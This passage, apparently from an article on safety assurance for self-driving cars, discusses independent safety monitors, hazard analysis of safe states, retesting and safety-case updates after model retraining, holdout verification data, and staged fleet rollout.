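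The monitor also has to fail in different situations from the planner. If the planner misses one hazard in 1,000 and the monitor one in 100, together they would miss one in 100,000 if their errors were independent. If the monitor misses every hazard that the planner misses, the combined rate is still one in 1,000. Using different sensors or a method that does not learn from the same data makes shared errors less likely, but the developer still has to measure the combined rate.

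The safe state needs its own hazard analysis, because a monitor that made the car pull over after a collision would repeat Cruise's mistake.

### Reopening the case after retraining

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a shift from assembling the safety case at the end of development to updating it throughout the system's life. For a learned system, this means recording which version of the model produced each piece of evidence. After retraining, test results from the old version no longer directly support claims about the new one.

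In a system with separate stages, a developer can sometimes retest only part of the system after a change. If engineers retrain only the pedestrian detector, they need to repeat its tests and those of every stage that uses its output, but not the brake measurements. With an end-to-end model, training on construction zones could change how the car behaves around cyclists, so the developer should rerun the full set of driving scenarios even when the intended change is small. Thresholds such as SMIRK's 0.448 also need rechecking because the same score may mean something different in the new model.

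Tests become weaker evidence the more a team reuses them. Hawkins and colleagues require separate data for verification, but a team that picks the best of 20 retrained models by their verification scores is in effect using that data for development. The chosen model may have scored best only because it suits those particular recordings. People outside the development team should hold some of the data, add new scenes to it, and use it only for the final decision.

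The developer should then release the new model in steps, first with safety operators and then in a small part of the driverless fleet. For each step, the safety case should state in advance which indicator readings would stop the release. The previous version should remain ready to reinstall, as long as the evidence for its safety still applies to the roads where the cars are driving.
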